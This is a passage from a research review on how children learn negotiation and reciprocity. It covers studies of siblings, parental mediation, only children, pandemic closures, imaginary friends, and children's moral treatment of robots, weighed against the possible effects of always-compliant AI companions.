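The same pairs also raced toy cars along a track too narrow for two. Friends followed the rules more and enjoyed the race more, but how they raced did not predict whether they stayed friends. Fonzi and colleagues point out that the experimenter had set the rules of the race, whereas with the egg the children had to work out both a procedure and a solution. The card game that Kahn's imaginary boy plays with his robot resembles the race. He could become very good at following its rules without having to settle which game to play.

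The freedom to leave also affects how friends quarrel. Fonzi and colleagues cite a review by Willard Hartup, which found that in a playroom or schoolyard, children tend to minimize conflict with friends to avoid losing their company. When an adult seats them together to do a set task, friends may disagree more than non-friends, perhaps because they feel safe enough to.

Siblings have to live together even when they quarrel. *Ingredients of Successful Sibling Relationships* (Kramer, 2010) describes Judy Dunn's observations of siblings at home, who switched rapidly between threats and shared laughter with what Dunn called a "devastating lack of inhibition". Dunn thought this mixture helped children understand other people. Laursen and Hafen cite later work by Dunn in which conflict with siblings and friends was associated with a better understanding of other people's feelings, though the researchers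 measured both at the same time.

A fight that would end a friendship may change little between siblings. In *Young adolescents' conflicts with siblings and friends* (1997), 112 children aged 10 to 14 rated their closest sibling and their best friend. The children's ratings of how important and satisfying the friendship was varied with how often the friends clashed, but the study found no such link for siblings. Laursen and Hafen suspect that children benefit more from conflict in relationships they chose, because they can apply what they learn to the next friendship.

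### More quarrelling is not better

The evidence is against the idea that children who quarrel more will negotiate better, though Piaget's argument could suggest it. Tucker (2015) cites studies linking sibling conflict and aggression to depression, anxiety, aggressive behaviour and delinquency. Laursen and Hafen describe research in which coercive conflict with siblings predicted a steeper rise in antisocial behaviour during early and middle adolescence. They found no evidence that coercive conflict leads to anything good.

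The quality of the relationship matters as well as the manner of the quarrel. Ryan Adams and Laursen measured how often adolescents clashed with parents and friends, and compared this with their school grades, withdrawal and delinquency. In good relationships, adolescents with an average amount of conflict did at least as well as those with none, but those with more than the average did worse. In poor relationships, every increase in conflict went with worse outcomes. These are correlations, and troubled teenagers may well start more arguments, but the findings make it hard to argue that quarrelling is useful practice for everyone.

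Laursen and Hafen also suggest that people get most of the benefit of constructive conflict from a fairly small number of disagreements. If so, a child who spends four afternoons a week with an obliging robot and the fifth arguing with a good friend over what to build might lose very little. But this is a hypothesis, and they admit that almost nothing is known about how the effects of conflict differ with age, so we don't know how many good arguments a six-year-old needs.

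### Teaching parents to mediate

Parents have long received contradictory advice about sibling fights. The psychiatrist Rudolf Dreikurs told them to stay out, arguing that children fight to get attention and never learn to settle disputes if an adult does it for them. But Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999) observed 88 families and found that further conflict tended to follow when parents did nothing, particularly between younger siblings. Older siblings, however, were less involved with each other and less close when their mothers intervened in any way.

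Observation can't settle whether parents help by intervening, because they step in when a fight is already going badly. Parents also intervene in different ways. Most act as judges and decide, for example, who gets the remote control. A parent who mediates runs the discussion but leaves the decision to the children.

Siddiqui and Ross, in *Mediation as a Method of Parent Intervention in Children's Disputes* (2004), randomly assigned 48 Canadian families to a mediation group or a control group. Each family had a child of about eight and a half and a sibling of about five and a half. Mothers in the mediation group spent 60 to 90 minutes learning a four-stage procedure. The mother first gets the children to agree to ground rules, such as not interrupting. She then helps each child say what the dispute is about, asks how each one feels and why they want what they want, and finally asks them for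 solutions.

During the following week, the trained mothers reported mediating 2.5 disputes on average, compared with 0.4 in the control group. They reported imposing or suggesting an outcome 0.2 times, compared with 1.6. Both groups then came to a laboratory to discuss a recurring quarrel from home, most often over who could use shared belongings such as the family computer.

The training made the most difference to the younger children, as these counts of families show. There were 24 in each group.

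| During the discussion | Mediation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Older child talked about feelings | 19 | 9 |
| Younger child talked about feelings | 19 | 2 |
| Younger child gave reasons | 15 | 8 |
| Younger child's idea settled the matter | 7 | 1 |
| Mother's idea settled the matter | 1 | 8 |

An older sibling usually talks better and pushes harder, so siblings are not the equals that Piaget had in mind. The mothers made them more equal for a few minutes by insisting on turns and asking both children what they wanted.

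Mediation did not clearly lead to more compromise. All 24 mediation families reached a compromise, but so did 21 of the control families. Twelve mediation families and six control families agreed to treat each other differently in future, but that difference could be due to chance. The mothers were also in the room, under instructions to mediate, so the session measured what children can do with a mediator's help, a week after their mother's training, rather than what they had learned to do alone.

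A later trial of the same method, with children aged three and a half to eleven, addressed that weakness. Seven months after the training, the researchers filmed the siblings negotiating without a parent. Children from the mediation families were more likely to ask each other for plans, suggest plans and talk about feelings. The younger ones also got what they wanted more often. This is the best evidence that adults can help children learn a skill they then use by themselves.

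There are few other trials to compare with these. *Strengthening Sibling Relationships* (2024) describes a review that found only five programmes aimed at sibling conflict and aggression, two of which taught parents to mediate. Children's social skills and relationships improved, but the effects were small. A 2021 meta-analysis by Patty Leijten and colleagues found eight parenting programmes for sibling relationships that had been tested in a randomised trial.

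### Teaching it at school

Schools teach negotiation in lessons, and some train pupils to mediate between classmates. Siddiqui and Ross summarise studies by David and Roger Johnson and colleagues in which untrained pupils mostly left conflicts unresolved or took them to an adult. Trained pupils negotiated and found new solutions, and they were still using the steps they had learned months later, at home as well as at school. Parents and children in a study by Deborah Gentry and Wayne Benenson thought siblings fought less after one of them had trained as a school mediator, but the study had only 27 mediators and no comparison group.

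The gains are smaller when researchers look at serious misbehaviour. Garrard and Lipsey, in *Conflict Resolution Education and Antisocial Behavior in U.S. Schools* (2007), pooled more than 25 years of studies covering kindergarten to twelfth grade. According to CrimeSolutions, a website on which the US Department of Justice rates programmes, the average effect was 0.53 standard deviations for students aged 14 to 17 and 0.06 for children aged 6 to 9. The effect for the older students is respectable for a school programme, but the effect for the younger children is close to zero.

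Young children may still be able to learn to negotiate despite that gap. Garrard and Lipsey measured antisocial behaviour, and a seven-year-old could become much better at sharing a football without it showing up in a count of fights. Other reviews also find that skills improve more reliably than conduct. The EPPI Centre's *Conflict resolution*, a summary of a systematic review of school programmes, reports that pupils generally retained what they had learned and that some programmes had lasting effects on behaviour. But Students for Peace, a large programme evaluated in eight schools, did not reduce aggression. *Children's peer relationships in schools* (2022) questions both the evidence for such teaching and the hidden agendas that may come with it.

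### Which parts of a quarrel matter

A child can't practise negotiation unless somebody wants something different, but it is less clear whether that has to be the person she is talking to. *The influence of peer collaboration of interpersonal negotiation strategies* reports on 60 male undergraduates who worked on imaginary conflicts, 40 of them in pairs for one session and 20 always alone. Those who had worked with a partner reasoned at a higher level afterwards, even when they were alone again, while the others did not improve. The partners were discussing other people's disputes and weren't competing for anything themselves, but they were adults with years of real quarrels behind them. Laursen and Hafen cite an experiment in which preteens' constructive disagreements with friends were associated with better problem-solving, but the problems were scientific and nobody had to give anything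 up.

The argument for a partner who can refuse comes mostly from how bargaining works. If Sam can't say no, Leila has no reason to find out what would make him say yes. Children's behaviour fits this, both in Melis's sticker task, where one child could block the other, and in the care they take with friends who are free to leave. But no experiment has assigned some children to play for months with partners who refuse and others with partners who don't, so how much this affects their negotiating is unknown.

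There is somewhat better evidence that having a relationship worth keeping matters. The findings on the Italian friendships and on Adams and Laursen's adolescents both suggest this, and Frey (2005) cites research in which children with friendly aims in a conflict had more friends than children who wanted to retaliate. All of this evidence is correlational, and it doesn't establish what counts as a relationship worth keeping. A child may be very fond of a talking bear even though she doesn't have to treat it well to keep it.

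Only help from adults is supported by randomised trials, but the trials are small and the school results for young children are weak. Siblings benefited when the adult kept the discussion going and the children chose the outcome. Church and Bateman (2022), in *Conflict*, note that children in early education turn to a teacher when a dispute becomes repetitive and neither side gives way. Selman and Glidden (1987), in *Negotiation Strategies for Youth*, built a school programme on a similar idea, in which an assertive child and an unassertive one met an adult trainer for an hour a week over eight to ten weeks.

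The mediation trials don't show that an adult's help can replace another child, though. Each mother was dealing with two children who both wanted the computer, and the trials varied only how she responded, so they didn't test whether the same coaching would work for a child who had nobody to disagree with.

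## What do only children, pandemic cohorts and imaginary friends tell us?

No experiment has raised children with obedient machines, but some children get less practice with other children because they have no siblings or because their preschool closed for months. If missing that practice does serious harm, these children should be noticeably worse at getting along with others. Many children also have companions who aren't people, from teddy bears to invisible friends, and these give some idea of what a talking toy would add or replace.

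### Growing up without siblings

In 2004 the American sociologists Douglas Downey and Dennis Condron found that kindergarten teachers rated children with at least one sibling as more socially skilled than only children. In a 2010 Scientific American report, *Only children not so lonely*, Downey said that only children catch up as they get older, citing a follow-up then awaiting publication.

However, the published follow-up, *Number of Siblings and Social Skills Revisited Among American Fifth Graders* (Downey, Condron and Yucel, 2013), found that children without siblings gained no more social skills between kindergarten and fifth grade than children with siblings. The researchers, who analysed data on 11,820 children, had expected years of contact with classmates to close the gap.

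Downey and a colleague, Bobbitt-Zeher, found a different result among more than 13,000 American adolescents. Schoolmates named only children as friends as often as they named those with siblings. In Ohio State University's *Growing up without sibs doesn't hurt social skills*, Bobbitt-Zeher suggests that the results may differ because one study used teachers' ratings and the other used friendship nominations, or because teenagers have had years of practice with peers. The fifth-grade result makes the practice explanation less convincing, unless only children mostly catch up after the age of about 11.

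A child can also have friends and still handle conflict badly. *Are only children missing out?* compared only children with first-borns and second-borns in a sample of 139 elementary school pupils. The only children had about as many close friends as the others, and the friendships were as good. But their classmates as a group liked them less, and they were more likely to be aggressive and to be victims of aggression. The study suggests that having a sibling may be especially useful for learning to manage conflict. Of all this research, it comes closest to addressing the worry about negotiation, but the sample was small, and parents who have one child may differ in other ways from parents who have two.

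Siblings may also help in ways that have little to do with conflict. A University of Cambridge study followed 140 children from the age of two and found that younger siblings often heard emotionally rich language from older ones, even when the older child was teasing them or arguing. By age six, the younger children talked about emotions almost as well as their siblings. If such talk accounts for much of the benefit, a talkative AI companion could supply some of what an only child misses, but the study did not include one.

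### China's only children

In the United States, an only child can learn from classmates who have argued with siblings since they were toddlers. After China introduced its one-child policy in 1979, many only children in its cities had classmates who were only children too. If practice with siblings were essential for learning reciprocity and negotiation, the effects should have been easy to see there.

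An early study, *Comparative study of behavioral qualities of only children and sibling children* (Jiao, Ji and Jing, 1986), matched 180 pairs of children from the Beijing area, aged 4 to 6 or 9 to 10. The only children were more egocentric, and the children with siblings were more cooperative and had more prestige among their peers.

Later studies mostly failed to replicate this finding. *Only Children and Sibling Children in Urban China* compared 498 only children with 67 children with siblings in Shanghai, using ratings by classmates and teachers, and found no significant differences in social behaviour or peer relationships. It suggests that Chinese society may have changed since the earlier research. *Comparison of Personality-Traits of Only and Sibling School-Children in Beijing* found no difference in teacher-rated interpersonal skills between 473 only children and 444 children with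 siblings in Beijing primary schools.

The largest recent studies find small differences, and not always in the same direction. *Differences in Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Results* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2022) compared Beijing pupils matched on family income, type of household and similar characteristics. Only children reported slightly better relationships with their peers than pupils with siblings did, scoring 5.29 against 5.03 in fifth grade and 5.10 against 4.91 in eighth grade, gaps of about 0.13 and 0.10 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, a child picked at random from the higher-scoring group would score above one picked at random from the other group about 53% of the time.

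A sibling seems to help younger children even less. In *The sibling effect on neurodevelopment of preschoolers*, Dai, Williams and colleagues (2022) asked the parents of 115,915 Chinese preschoolers about their children's development. After adjustment for family circumstances, children with one sibling scored 0.48 points higher on personal and social skills than only children, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Children whose mothers had a college degree scored about 2 points higher than the rest, though that gap is unadjusted.

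Researchers have also tested adults who grew up under China's one-child policy. *Are only-children different?* (Carlsson, Lampi and colleagues, 2022) reports on games played for money by people born between 1976 and 1986 in three cities. In the bargaining game, one player proposed how to split 40 yuan and the other could refuse, leaving both with nothing. In another game, players could keep their tokens or put them into a fund that benefited the whole group. The policy had no significant effect on how people behaved in either game. An earlier experiment in Beijing by Lisa Cameron and colleagues had found that people born after the policy began were less trusting and less trustworthy, though no less altruistic. Carlsson and colleagues point out that Beijing was unusual because it had enforced family planning strictly even before 1979.

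Having no sibling is like having an always-compliant companion in that nobody at home competes for the same toy. But only children may be lonely, and loneliness gives a child a reason to look for playmates. A companion that is always pleasant could weaken that reason. Studies of only children can't detect this effect, so they may underestimate what a companion would do.

### When preschools closed

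In spring 2020, COVID-19 closures cut millions of children off from their classmates. Young children lost far more contact than they would by spending an hour a day with a talking bear, but the closures lasted for only a small part of their childhood.

Kästner, Ernst and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in social behavioral developmental risks in preschool children*, followed 786 children in a relatively poor region of north-eastern Germany. Preschool staff rated the children's social behaviour at age 3, in autumn 2019, and again at age 4, in autumn 2020. The checklist for 4-year-olds included waiting for a turn, considering other children's wishes and following the rules of a game. The share of children with a possible developmental problem in social behaviour fell from 18.2% to 12.4%.

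Some improvement is normal at that age. In the two previous years, the share of children at risk fell by 12% and 18% from one autumn to the next, but over the pandemic year it fell by 32%. Closing preschools probably didn't itself improve social skills. The preschools had reopened in August, and having the same staff look after the same children may have helped. Staff who hadn't seen a child for months may also have rated them more generously. Still, if a few months without classmates did lasting damage to turn-taking, these ratings should have got worse.

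Other studies have mixed results, and *A Snapshot of Peer Relationships in Children and Youth* concludes the same about preschoolers. Kästner and colleagues cite a Japanese study and an English one that found no significant change in young children's social and emotional behaviour, and a Finnish study of only 22 children in which prosocial skills (being kind and helpful to others) declined. *The impact of lockdown on child adjustment* found that lockdown increased preschoolers' emotional symptoms but had no significant direct effect on prosocial behaviour.

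The evidence on schoolchildren is a little less reassuring. *Assessing the influence of COVID-19 lockdown measures on cognition and behavior* surveyed 906 children in southern Ethiopia, some before the lockdown and some after. The average prosocial score was 7.71 before and 7.42 after, a drop of about 0.13 standard deviations, which is at the edge of statistical significance.

All these studies have trouble separating the effects of lost playtime from those of everything else that went wrong in 2020, including frightened parents and lost income. The increase in distress could have had many causes, so the lack of a large decline in cooperation is more informative. Some of the studies that Kästner and colleagues review found more emotional and other problems during lockdown in only children, which fits the idea that children need somebody to play with.

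### A week without screens

If too little contact with people does harm, more of it should help, and a study of American sixth-graders is often cited as proof. In *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills*, Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues (2014) tested 51 children before and after a school trip to a camp that banned phones, televisions and computers, and compared them with 54 children from the same school who had an ordinary week of lessons. Both groups normally spent about four and a half hours a day texting, watching television and playing video games.

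The children had to name the emotions in photographs of faces and in video scenes with the speech removed.

| | Camp: Monday | Camp: Friday | School: Monday | School: Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 48 faces | 14.02 | 9.41 | 12.24 | 9.81 |
| Video emotions correct | 26% | 31% | 28% | 28% |

The campers improved more on both tests, by 0.33 standard deviations for faces and 0.66 for videos. These effects are suspiciously large for five days. Jarrett (2014), in *Did a five-day camp without digital devices really boost children's interpersonal skills?*, objects that the researchers did not assign children to the groups at random and that the two groups' weeks differed in far more than screen use. The campers also scored lower at the start, when they took the test straight off the bus and may have been tired or excited. By Friday they had roughly caught up on faces and were ahead on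 videos.

Even if the camp improved their skills, reading a face is only a small part of settling a quarrel. Leila may see from Sam's scowl that he is cross about the digger, but she still has to think of an offer.

Comparing whole generations of children gives less support to fears about screens. In *Kids These Days*, Downey and Gibbs (2020) compared national samples of American children from 1998 and 2010. Teachers and parents rated the later group's face-to-face social skills no worse than the earlier group's. Within each group, children with heavy screen use developed much like those with little, except that those who went online for games or social networking many times a day had lower social skills. Either the time online held them back, or children who found their classmates difficult preferred to be online. Both groups grew up before AI companions could hold a conversation, so the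 study can't rule out that a machine a child treats as a friend displaces more face-to-face interaction than television did.

### Imaginary friends who misbehave

Children have long made up companions that have no needs of their own. By age seven, about 65% of children have had an imaginary companion, according to *Imaginary Companions* (Taylor and Mottweiler, 2008). The figure is 37% for invisible friends alone, excluding companions based on toys.

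Taylor and Mottweiler, who drew on almost two decades of interviews with hundreds of children and adults, report that children often describe imaginary friends who are bossy, argumentative or disobedient. These friends turn up when they like, refuse to share and want to play something else. One child complained, "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair." Some children do invent friends who agree with everything and always want to play the same game as the child. Taylor and Mottweiler do not say what percentage of imaginary friends are difficult, and most of the families were white and middle-class.

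This suggests that at least some children find an obliging friend dull. It may also be a form of rehearsal. *The psychological significance of play with imaginary companions in early childhood* argues that such play lets children try out events from real relationships without risk, although they miss the immediate feedback that a real playmate gives. It is unclear whether arguing with an imaginary friend makes a child better at arguing with real ones. *The bully in my mind*, a thesis based on interviews with 107 children aged 3 to 8, notes that earlier research had not looked at whether bad relationships with imaginary friends have benefits.

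Imaginary companions don't seem to replace real friends. Taylor and Mottweiler cite research in which children with imaginary companions tended to be less shy and better at understanding other people. But sociable children may be more likely to invent friends, so this doesn't show that a companion without needs is good for children.

Children almost always know that their invisible friends are imaginary. Of 86 children with such friends, 83 showed no sign of thinking the friend was real, two were a little unclear, and one seemed to believe it. A talking toy is harder to classify as real or pretend because it does answer.

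The biggest difference is that a child has to make up an imaginary friend's half of the conversation, while software produces a chatbot's half. A girl whose invisible friend refuses to share has to imagine why and then think of a reply, so she practises taking both points of view. If a chatbot companion replaced this kind of play, she could get less of that practice even if she saw her real friends as often as before. This is an inference from how the two kinds of play work, and it would apply to a disobedient chatbot as well as a compliant one.

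### Dolls and pets

Most people would compare an AI toy to a doll or a pet. Each shares some of its features, as the table shows.

| | Answers in words | Can refuse | Has needs | Who decides what it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doll | No | No | No | The child |
| Imaginary companion | In the child's mind | If the child imagines it | If the child imagines it | The child |
| Dog or cat | No | Yes | Yes | The animal |
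| Always-compliant companion | Yes | No | No | Mostly its maker |
| Another child | Yes | Yes | Yes | The other child |

Dolls are as obedient as any machine, and generations of children have owned them without obviously becoming domineering. This is a fair reply to the claim that owning an obedient toy is harmful in itself, but it is a weaker defence of AI toys, because dolls are silent. Taylor and Mottweiler note that children as young as two or three talk to their stuffed animals and listen to what they have to say, though the child has to make up the answers. A silent doll is also unlikely to keep a child from going out to play with a friend.

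A child with a pet has to consider its needs, although in many families a parent feeds it. A cat that has had enough will leave, and it may scratch a child who pulls its tail. This gives the child a reason to treat it well, which an always-compliant AI companion does not. But a cat can't suggest taking turns or explain why it is cross, so a pet gives the child little practice at bargaining.

### How much could a child lose?

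For a child who goes to school and has friends, these cases make a large displacement effect unlikely. Only children spend their whole childhood without a sibling, yet the differences between them and other children, where the size is known, are around a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and some are in only children's favour. An AI companion that takes up part of the afternoon would usually displace less contact than growing up without a sibling does. The pandemic closures removed much more contact for a few months, and still didn't produce a clear decline in how well young children cooperated.

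This reassurance is limited because most of the studies used broad ratings of social skills. A teacher could rate a boy as friendly and helpful without noticing that he always gives in, or that he gets his way by sulking. The one study that looked closely at aggression between classmates found a disadvantage for only children, and the fifth-grade follow-up suggests that years at school don't necessarily make up for less practice at home.

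Children have the most to lose when an AI companion would replace most of their remaining contact with other children. A four-year-old with no siblings who doesn't go to preschool may have only one regular playmate, so spending an hour with a toy instead would take away a large share of her week's time with other children. An older child who has trouble making friends and goes online many times a day could be in a similar position. No study here measured how such children do with an AI companion, and an average across thousands of children could hide serious harm to a few of them.

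## Do children think a robot can be wronged, and how do they treat it?

If a girl kicks her neighbour's bicycle, she wrongs the neighbour, but if she kicks the neighbour's dog, most people would say she wrongs the dog too. In philosophers' terms, the dog has moral standing, meaning that it can be wronged, and the bicycle doesn't. A child who thinks a robot is like the bicycle has no reason to give it a turn or say sorry to it. So whether children believe a robot can be wronged affects whether they could practise reciprocity with a robot companion at all.

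### A robot in the closet

The story of the boy and his glass of water comes from an experiment that is still one of the most detailed on this question. Kahn and colleagues introduced 30 children in each of three age groups (9, 12 and 15) to Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. A hidden operator controlled what it did and said. Robovie shook hands, talked about the coral in an aquarium, asked the child to move a ball out of its way and complimented the child's shoes, wrongly calling them orange. More than half of the children did not correct the mistake, and some said afterwards that they had wanted to be polite. After a round of the guessing game I Spy, Robovie asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

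A second experimenter interrupted the next round while Robovie was still guessing and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and the game didn't matter to it. Robovie replied that the game did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. At the closet door it pleaded that it was scared of the dark, and the experimenter put it inside.

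In the interview that followed, 54% of the children said it had been wrong to put Robovie in the closet. Nearly all (98%) said it would be wrong to do the same to a person, and none objected to putting a broom in a closet. In each age group, more children objected to the interrupted game than to the closet.

| | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
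| Wrong to stop its turn | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| Agreed with Robovie that this was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| Robovie should get paid for its work | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

The 88% is probably a little high, because the interviewer repeated Robovie's complaint and asked whether the child agreed with it. When the interviewer asked neutrally whether stopping the turn had been all right, 73% said it had not.

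Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test to separate moral judgments from good manners. A child passed if she called the act wrong, said it would still be wrong in a country where everybody did it, and gave a reason about fairness to the robot or its welfare. For putting the robot in the closet, 31% of the children passed. Only 74% passed when the victim was a person, so the test is demanding, but the gap is still large.

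Kahn and colleagues had Robovie object to being put in the closet in front of every child. They had no comparison group in which it went without protest, so nobody can tell how much of the children's sympathy came from its protests, or how they would have regarded an obedient robot. Most of the children also believed the protests were Robovie's own. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought a person at a computer was controlling the robot, 81% said that child was mistaken.

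### Hitting a robot that follows instructions

Shen used a robot much closer to an obedient companion. Momo, which was sold in shops, was about a foot tall, had a smartphone for a face and worked without a hidden operator. The children, 60 aged 8 or 9 and 60 aged 14 or 15, had a printed sheet of things to say to it, and Momo replied by describing its hobbies, dancing or telling a fart joke. It often misunderstood them, but it didn't refuse. Half of each age group met only an on-screen version, the same phone without the body.

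After about eight minutes, another adult came in and asked Momo how it was. Momo was not programmed to answer that, so it gave a reply meant for a different question. The adult tried five times, complained that this was frustrating and hit Momo on the head with a book. Momo looked dazed and said it had lost some data.

All 30 of the younger children who met the robot said that hitting it was wrong, and so did 27 of the 30 teenagers. Under a three-part test like Kahn's, the figures were 93% for the younger children and 43% for the teenagers. For the on-screen version, they fell to 47% and 17%. If the difference between the robot and its on-screen version holds for newer products, a child might feel she owes more to a talking bear than to a chatbot running the same software, though Shen tested neither.

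Children can therefore think that someone has wronged a robot even if it never refuses anything. The gap between Shen's 93% and Kahn's 31% doesn't show that obedient robots earn more sympathy, because a blow to the head is worse than being put in a closet, the two robots had little in common, and Momo reported that the blow had damaged it.

Some of the disapproval must also have been of an adult losing their temper. Of the younger children who met the robot, 70% said it would be wrong to hit even an ordinary mobile phone. Only one of them passed the stricter test for the phone, which required both disapproval and a reason that concerned the phone itself. When discussing Momo, the younger children mostly talked about its feelings.

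### Why teenagers are more doubtful

Teenagers gave the robot less moral standing than younger children did in both experiments. Kahn and colleagues added up the answers to 14 moral questions, and the 15-year-olds averaged 5.6, compared with 8.6 for the 9- and 12-year-olds. Nearly half of the 15-year-olds (14 of 30) belonged to a group that doubted Robovie had much of a mind, social life or moral claim, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. But most of the other 15-year-olds took its moral claims fairly seriously.

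Kahn and colleagues declined to conclude that children simply grow out of a mistake, because they hadn't interviewed any adults and adolescents might be the most sceptical age group. An earlier study, Rachel Severson's 2010 dissertation on the robot dinosaur, makes it unlikely that scepticism peaks in adolescence. According to Shen, 42% of 7-year-olds, 52% of 10-year-olds and only 12% of adults in that study gave moral reasons against hitting the dinosaur.

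Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom's *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* provides the best evidence on why this happens. It compared how 415 children and 156 adults judged a boy, a humanoid robot and some other targets. Children generally thought the robot had a mental life and moral standing, but older children were more likely to deny that it could feel anything and gave it less moral standing. On this account, teenagers apply much the same principle as younger children (don't hurt things that can feel) but are less likely to believe that a robot can feel.

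Shen similarly suggests that teenagers better understand what a robot is. But Shen also suggests that younger children may react to the sight of the blow without fully considering what was hit, or that Momo may have been too simple to interest a 14-year-old. Familiarity with gadgets doesn't seem to be the reason, since experience with phones, robots or computers did not predict what the children said.

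Teenagers can understand how a robot works and still sympathize with it. Of the 13 teenagers who passed the strict test for the robot, about half argued that its emotions were artificial but still counted. One participant, who had not mistaken Momo for a person, said that it still had feelings because they were "programmed into it".

The robot's shape may matter as well. *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* describes an experiment by Sommer and colleagues, who put a box over various things and asked children aged 4 to 10 whether that was acceptable. The children's concern for robots fell between their concern for living things and their concern for objects. Older children were more willing than younger ones to accept harm to objects and animal-shaped robots, but were no less concerned about humanoid robots. Since many AI toys are plush animals, children's concern for them might fade at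 an earlier age than the research on humanoids suggests.

### Feelings are only part of it

Flanagan and colleagues (2023), in *The minds of machines*, asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about two common household devices, Amazon's Alexa and the Roomba robot vacuum. The children thought Alexa had more thoughts and feelings than the Roomba. Yet they generally said it was wrong to yell at or harm either one, though older children were slightly more willing to accept it. This suggests that children's moral concern doesn't depend only on what they think a machine can feel.

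Some children may have been thinking of the machine's usefulness or its price. In *Empathy or Utility*, 80 children aged 4 to 8 made up a story with either a person or an AI and then said how they should treat their partner. Children in both groups thought they should treat their partner morally. Their reasons for treating a person well were about that person's needs and feelings, while their reasons for treating the AI well had more to do with how useful it was. A girl who speaks nicely to her talking bear because it tells good stories is behaving well, but she may stop when the bear gets boring.

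*Influence of Animallike Affective Non-verbal Behavior on Children's Perceptions* describes an experiment in which children credited an animal-like robot with more mental abilities when it behaved as though it had emotions. Children who saw more social qualities in the robot were less accepting of cruelty towards it, but this was not generally true of those who credited it with more mental abilities. A designer who wants children to be gentle with a toy may therefore have more success making it seem sociable than clever. However, this is a correlation, and gentle children may be more inclined to see a toy as sociable.

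What adults tell children about a robot also changes how children see it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed American children aged 6 to 9 pictures of four robots that differed only in colour. The experimenter said that one could think and remember, one could feel love and sadness, one could get hungry, tired and sick, and one could do none of these things. In the first of three studies, 95 children rated how much they wanted to be friends with each robot, from 0 to 3. The robot with none of these abilities averaged 1.19, while the other three averaged between 2.17 and 2.38, with no reliable difference between them. Ratings of niceness followed a similar pattern, with the robot that could feel love and sadness slightly ahead.

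These ratings measure appeal, and a child can want to befriend a robot without thinking she owes it anything. They do suggest that children aren't put off by a robot that has needs. The hungry, tired robot appealed to them as a friend about as much as the clever one did, though they only heard about its hunger and didn't have to feed it. However, children aged 8 and over were less keen to learn from that robot than from the clever one.

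How a robot behaves towards others can matter more to young children than the fact that it is a robot. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two small studies with 5- and 6-year-olds in Changsha, China. A vehicle was heading for one or more characters, and the child could press a switch to send it towards others. In the first study, some characters had followed everyday rules and others had broken them, for example by jumping a queue. In the second, some had protected people and others had hurt them. Each scene showed only humans or only robots, so children never had to choose between the two.

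The children based their choices almost entirely on the characters' past behaviour. They diverted the vehicle at least 97% of the time to save characters who had behaved well, whether human or robot. These rates are so close to 100% that the task could hardly have detected a preference for humans in those scenes. In one statistical analysis, children intervened slightly more often for humans overall, but a second analysis did not confirm this.

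Children in the second study did distinguish between humans and robots when rating how right it was to save characters who had hurt others. When the characters in the other lane had also hurt others, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 2.78 for saving humans and 2.28 for saving robots. Zeng and colleagues suggest that children give people some protection however badly they behave, but protect robots only if they behave well. If so, children might protect a companion that never misbehaves. But the study didn't ask whether the children thought robots could suffer, and the difference between the moral and the rule-following scenes was not statistically significant.

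### Care, help and kicks

Children's interview answers about robots may not match how they behave when they play with one. Some of the best evidence on their behaviour comes from studies that gave children both a robot and an ordinary toy. Shen describes research in which 80 preschoolers played with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and with a stuffed dog. Observers counted 683 attempts to get AIBO to respond, compared with 180 for the stuffed dog. They counted 39 instances of rough treatment, such as throwing, with AIBO and 184 with the stuffed dog.

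The children were clearly gentler with the robot, but this is weaker evidence of reciprocity than it seems. The observers counted telling the dog what to do as an attempt at reciprocity, so some of these exchanges were orders. AIBO also cost about $1,500, so the adults in the room may have been nervous about it, and the children may have been gentler because they noticed.

Toddlers also treated a robot gently when they had months to get used to it. Researchers placed the small humanoid robot QRIO in a day-care classroom for five months with children aged 18 to 24 months. The toddlers hugged it and put a blanket on it, and over time they treated it more as they treated one another. They were much rougher with a toy robot that the researchers had added for comparison.

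Three-year-olds will also help a robot that seems to be in difficulty. The experiment in *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* varied whether the robot seemed to act by itself and whether it was friendly, but neither affected how often the children helped. This resembles the early, unconditional help that Warneken found children give to people. But the experiment had no condition in which the robot didn't need help, so some children may just have wanted to join in with what it was doing.

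Children can be much less kind when they meet a robot in public. For *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues watched children around a humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Many kept blocking its path, some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it.

For *Why do children abuse robots?*, Nomura, Kanda and colleagues (2016) interviewed 23 children aged 5 to 9, over 13 days, about why they had seriously mistreated a robot. Most said they were curious about how it would react or that they enjoyed mistreating it. Most also thought of the robot as human-like, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

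This casts doubt on the idea that children will treat robots well as long as they think the robots have minds. For a child who wants a reaction, a robot that seems to notice is more fun to hit than an object that doesn't. But Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Most of the children who walked past politely may also have thought it was human-like, in which case the belief would explain neither behaviour. Children may also treat a companion at home quite differently from an unfamiliar robot in a corridor.

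Brščić and colleagues reduced children's abuse of a robot by predicting when abuse was likely and programming the robot to move away before it began. A playmate who gets kicked also moves away, but the researchers didn't test whether the children learned anything from the robot's departure.

### Returning a robot's cooperation

Helping a robot and hitting it are both one-sided acts. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) examined whether children adjust their behaviour to how a robot has treated someone else. Psychologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which people treat someone according to that person's reputation for helping others.

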